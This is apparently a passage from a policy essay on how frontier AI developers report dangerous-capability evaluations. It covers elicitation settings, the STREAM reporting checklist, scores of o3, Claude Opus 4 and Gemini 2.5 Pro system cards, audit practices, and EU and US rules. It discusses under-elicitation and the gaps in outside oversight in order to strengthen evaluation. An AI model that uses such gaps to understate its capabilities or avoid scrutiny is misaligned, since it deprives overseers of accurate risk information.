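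| Item | Entry in the invented report | What a reader couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the final version, without refusal training | whether the developer tested a weaker early version |
| Safeguards | all off | whether failures were really refusals |
| Tools | command line, debugger, internet access | whether the model lacked something an attacker would have |
| Scaffold | a simple loop, tuned on 20 practice tasks | how much a better scaffold might add |
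| Token budget | 50 million per attempt, with a curve that flattens at 20 million | whether the score was still rising |
| Attempts | ten per task | how many rare successes the test missed |
| Scoring | a task counts if the model finds the flag at least once | what "solved" means |
| Human baseline | professionals solved 60% in a day | how hard the tasks are |
| Result that would have changed the decision | 30% of tasks | how close the model came |

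Now delete the number of attempts. If the model had ten attempts at each task, it failed the other 41 tasks ten times each, which is decent evidence that it can't do many of them. If it had only one attempt, the other 41 could include a dozen tasks that it solves 10% of the time. Nine more independent attempts at each of these would add, on average,

12 × (1 − 0.9^9) ≈ 7.4 tasks

That would bring the total to about 16 of 50, or 33%, and the developer would have to add safeguards. Readers can't tell from the other eight entries which of the two cases is true. The claim may still be true, but outsiders could find out only by rerunning the test, and they may not have the questions.

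A complete report can also describe a poor test. In that case, at least, readers can see that it was poor.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed attempt to specify what a report should contain (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI published the checklist in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. This first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers, though much of it would also apply to hacking or AI research.

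| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | the danger that the test relates to, the results that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | the number and type of questions, how the developer set the marking criteria, who or what did the marking |
| Elicitation | the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques |
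| Model performance | average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | how well people did, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | the conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have overturned it, expected near-term progress, disagreements, the time allowed for studying the results before release |

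The last item in the table is easy to overlook, but it matters because a developer that gets its results the day before a launch has little chance to act on them, even if the test was good.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full credit for an honest account of a weak test. For each criterion, it defines a minimum that earns partial credit and a more complete answer that earns full credit.

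### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have written them to suit it. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, then resolved disagreements in a meeting. The companies also received the results and could object.

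Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automatic marking, so the comparison used 23. For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best example from any of the three cards. On that generous measure, the developers at least partly met 16 of the 23, including eight that they fully met.

Scores were lower for individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19 for its own.

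None of the three cards met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last two matter most for a rule-out claim, because without them readers can't estimate the shortfall or compare the score with a threshold.

Reed and colleagues use SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions to show how much one detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio made them pick every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid the improvement. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI had no standard to follow.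 But readers also needed to know that scores in the easier format might have reached their ceiling.

Google DeepMind's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which makes the same results look much more worrying. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took the harder version of that test.

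Anthropic's card included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, with too little description for readers to tell whether the questions tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. They also picked companies that disclosed more than most, so the results probably overstate how much the industry as a whole reported at the time.

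### What newer checks found

No one seems to have published a 2026 system card's score against STREAM. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some evidence supports this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies, credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in its cyber tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and results from five attempts on some biology tests.

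Other checks are broader but less relevant to dangerous capabilities. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the safety-critical ones.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the maximum number of tokens. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and test, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the settings and the developers disclosed none.

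Some of that difference may come from how Reuel and colleagues gathered the data. They took results from a shared database, which can import records directly from the testing software that many outsiders use. A developer may have described its settings somewhere that the database doesn't capture. The dataset is still large enough to show how rarely anyone checks a score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% cutoff about half the time.

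### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM barely covers the people who ran the test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report also describe who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They add that evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

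Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these points, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what they tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers evaluator selection and payment. All seven reports by outside evaluators, among them METR, Apollo and AISI, scored zero on integrity, so the low average wasn't just the developers' fault. Readers of those seven reports couldn't have known whether the developer had paid for the work or chosen the evaluator. METR later began opening its reports with the terms of its confidentiality agreement, which shows that an evaluator can disclose such things without much trouble.

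Developers could also commit in advance to outside scrutiny of their methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

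| Commitment in the framework | Scores |
|---|---|
| Justify that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies 0% |
| Let outsiders vet or help design the evaluation protocols | no company above 25% |
| Let outsiders replicate the evaluations | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Not interfere with outsiders' findings | all 12 companies 0% |

The leading companies had therefore thought about elicitation but had promised almost nothing that would let anyone else check it. These scores measure written commitments, not conduct. A company can give outsiders access it never promised, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with embedded evaluators in late 2026, and can later withdraw it. The overall scores are low partly because the criteria are strict, but a framework combining the best commitment from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times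 the median.

### Would disclosure change the scores?

Nobody seems to have compared developers' results before and after they began to disclose more. In the evidence so far, the virology format and the missing expert scores changed what readers could conclude from o3's and Gemini's results, but did not change any developer's scores.

Disclosure could also change the scores. A developer that has to print "one attempt, safeguards on" beside a low score can expect criticism, and may decide that running the test properly is less trouble. Or it could drop the test and publish only tests it can describe without embarrassment. The published record would then look better even though the testing hadn't improved. Drug trial registration is only a loose comparison, because it required companies to commit to their plans as well as publish them.

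Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind a safety claim and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if they were inadequate. The assumptions include that the testers elicited the model adequately, that they considered every important route to harm, and that a model that fails the harmless stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one.

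A developer could then no longer treat a low score as reassuring by default. But the rule could be very hard to meet when the danger is a model acting on its own, because Barnett and Thiergart currently see no clear way to justify elicitation there. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they might have to halt work on every advanced model. Barnett and Thiergart would accept that for high-risk systems, but most developers would not.

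### Reasons to keep details private

Some details are dangerous to publish. A set of questions and answers about weapons could help someone build one, and an account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's member of an international network of government evaluators, warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar training material, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of them.

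Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as the design of a scaffold.

These are good reasons to withhold questions, attack methods and perhaps scaffold designs, but much weaker reasons to withhold the other items in the table of nine. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that a developer made ten attempts per task, switched off its safeguards or would have acted at 30%. A developer might reasonably object that it weighs many results together and has no single threshold. Reed and colleagues suggest that such a developer publish a non-binding example of a combination of results that would have raised its assessment.

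Redaction is a partial solution for details that really are sensitive. For example, a developer can print one sample question with the name of the pathogen removed. One question reveals little and is unlikely to spoil the whole test.

A developer or evaluator can also share more with some readers than with others. The Canadian guidance describes a public version of the report, a fuller version for governments and other trusted bodies, and a detailed list of weaknesses for the developer that has to fix them.

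Finally, an outsider can read the full record and confirm in the system card that the record supports the developer's account. STREAM gives credit for a withheld detail if the developer explains that it is sensitive and an independent party vouches for it. This check is only as reliable as the outsider, and if the developer chose and paid the outsider on undisclosed terms, readers can't verify the outsider's claim either. Saying only that the elicitation "followed best practice" also doesn't tell readers how much higher the score might have been with better elicitation. An outsider who has seen the full record could give a rough estimate of the shortfall without revealing any of the methods.

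### What the rules require in December 2026

A law can require developers to publish results without requiring them to let others test the model, or the reverse. US state laws mainly require publication, while the European Union's code puts more weight on testing and on confidential reports to a regulator.

| Rule | Standard for elicitation | What developers must publish | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
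| EU Code of Practice | state of the art, and at least equal to likely attackers | summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | mandatory before release, with exceptions; free access for some evaluators afterwards |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | none | safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | optional |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | none | similar to California | optional |
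| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | none | similar to California, plus a redacted audit report | optional, but annual compliance audits from 2028 |
| US federal framework of June 2026 | classified benchmark | no public results | voluntary government access |

Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is the only one of these rules with a detailed public standard for elicitation. When signatories elicit a model's capabilities, they must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and the tools that real users will have. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation.

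Before release, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on how they ran and scored each relevant test and how they elicited the model's capabilities, with human baselines where applicable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that developers can't show only the most reassuring transcripts. It must also state what would make their safety argument fail. The report covers most of the nine items, but the public may see little of it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls begin on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce took effect.

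Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model before release, unless they search and can't find any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exception applies only if the model scores no higher than the older one on a set of quick benchmarks, among other conditions. An under-elicited score could therefore help a developer avoid the outside test that would have exposed the under-elicitation. The code also requires good elicitation on those benchmarks, but the developer runs them. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

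After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. None of the 12 company frameworks contained such a promise.

The three state laws share most of their content. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as the most significant difference between Illinois's law and the other two. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may lawfully report that none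 did. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

The law does not require developers to publish token budgets, attempts or scaffolds. It only encourages them to follow industry best practice in their disclosures.

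From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own published framework, but the auditor has no duty to retest a model. If a developer promises in its framework to test a model with a single attempt and a small token budget, and does so, it could pass the audit even though the test shows very little.

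Under the federal framework, by contrast, the government does the testing and discloses hardly anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the executive order of June 2026 has national security agencies build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. A voluntary 30-day review covers those models before any trusted partner gets them. The federation objects that nobody outside this process could catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards.
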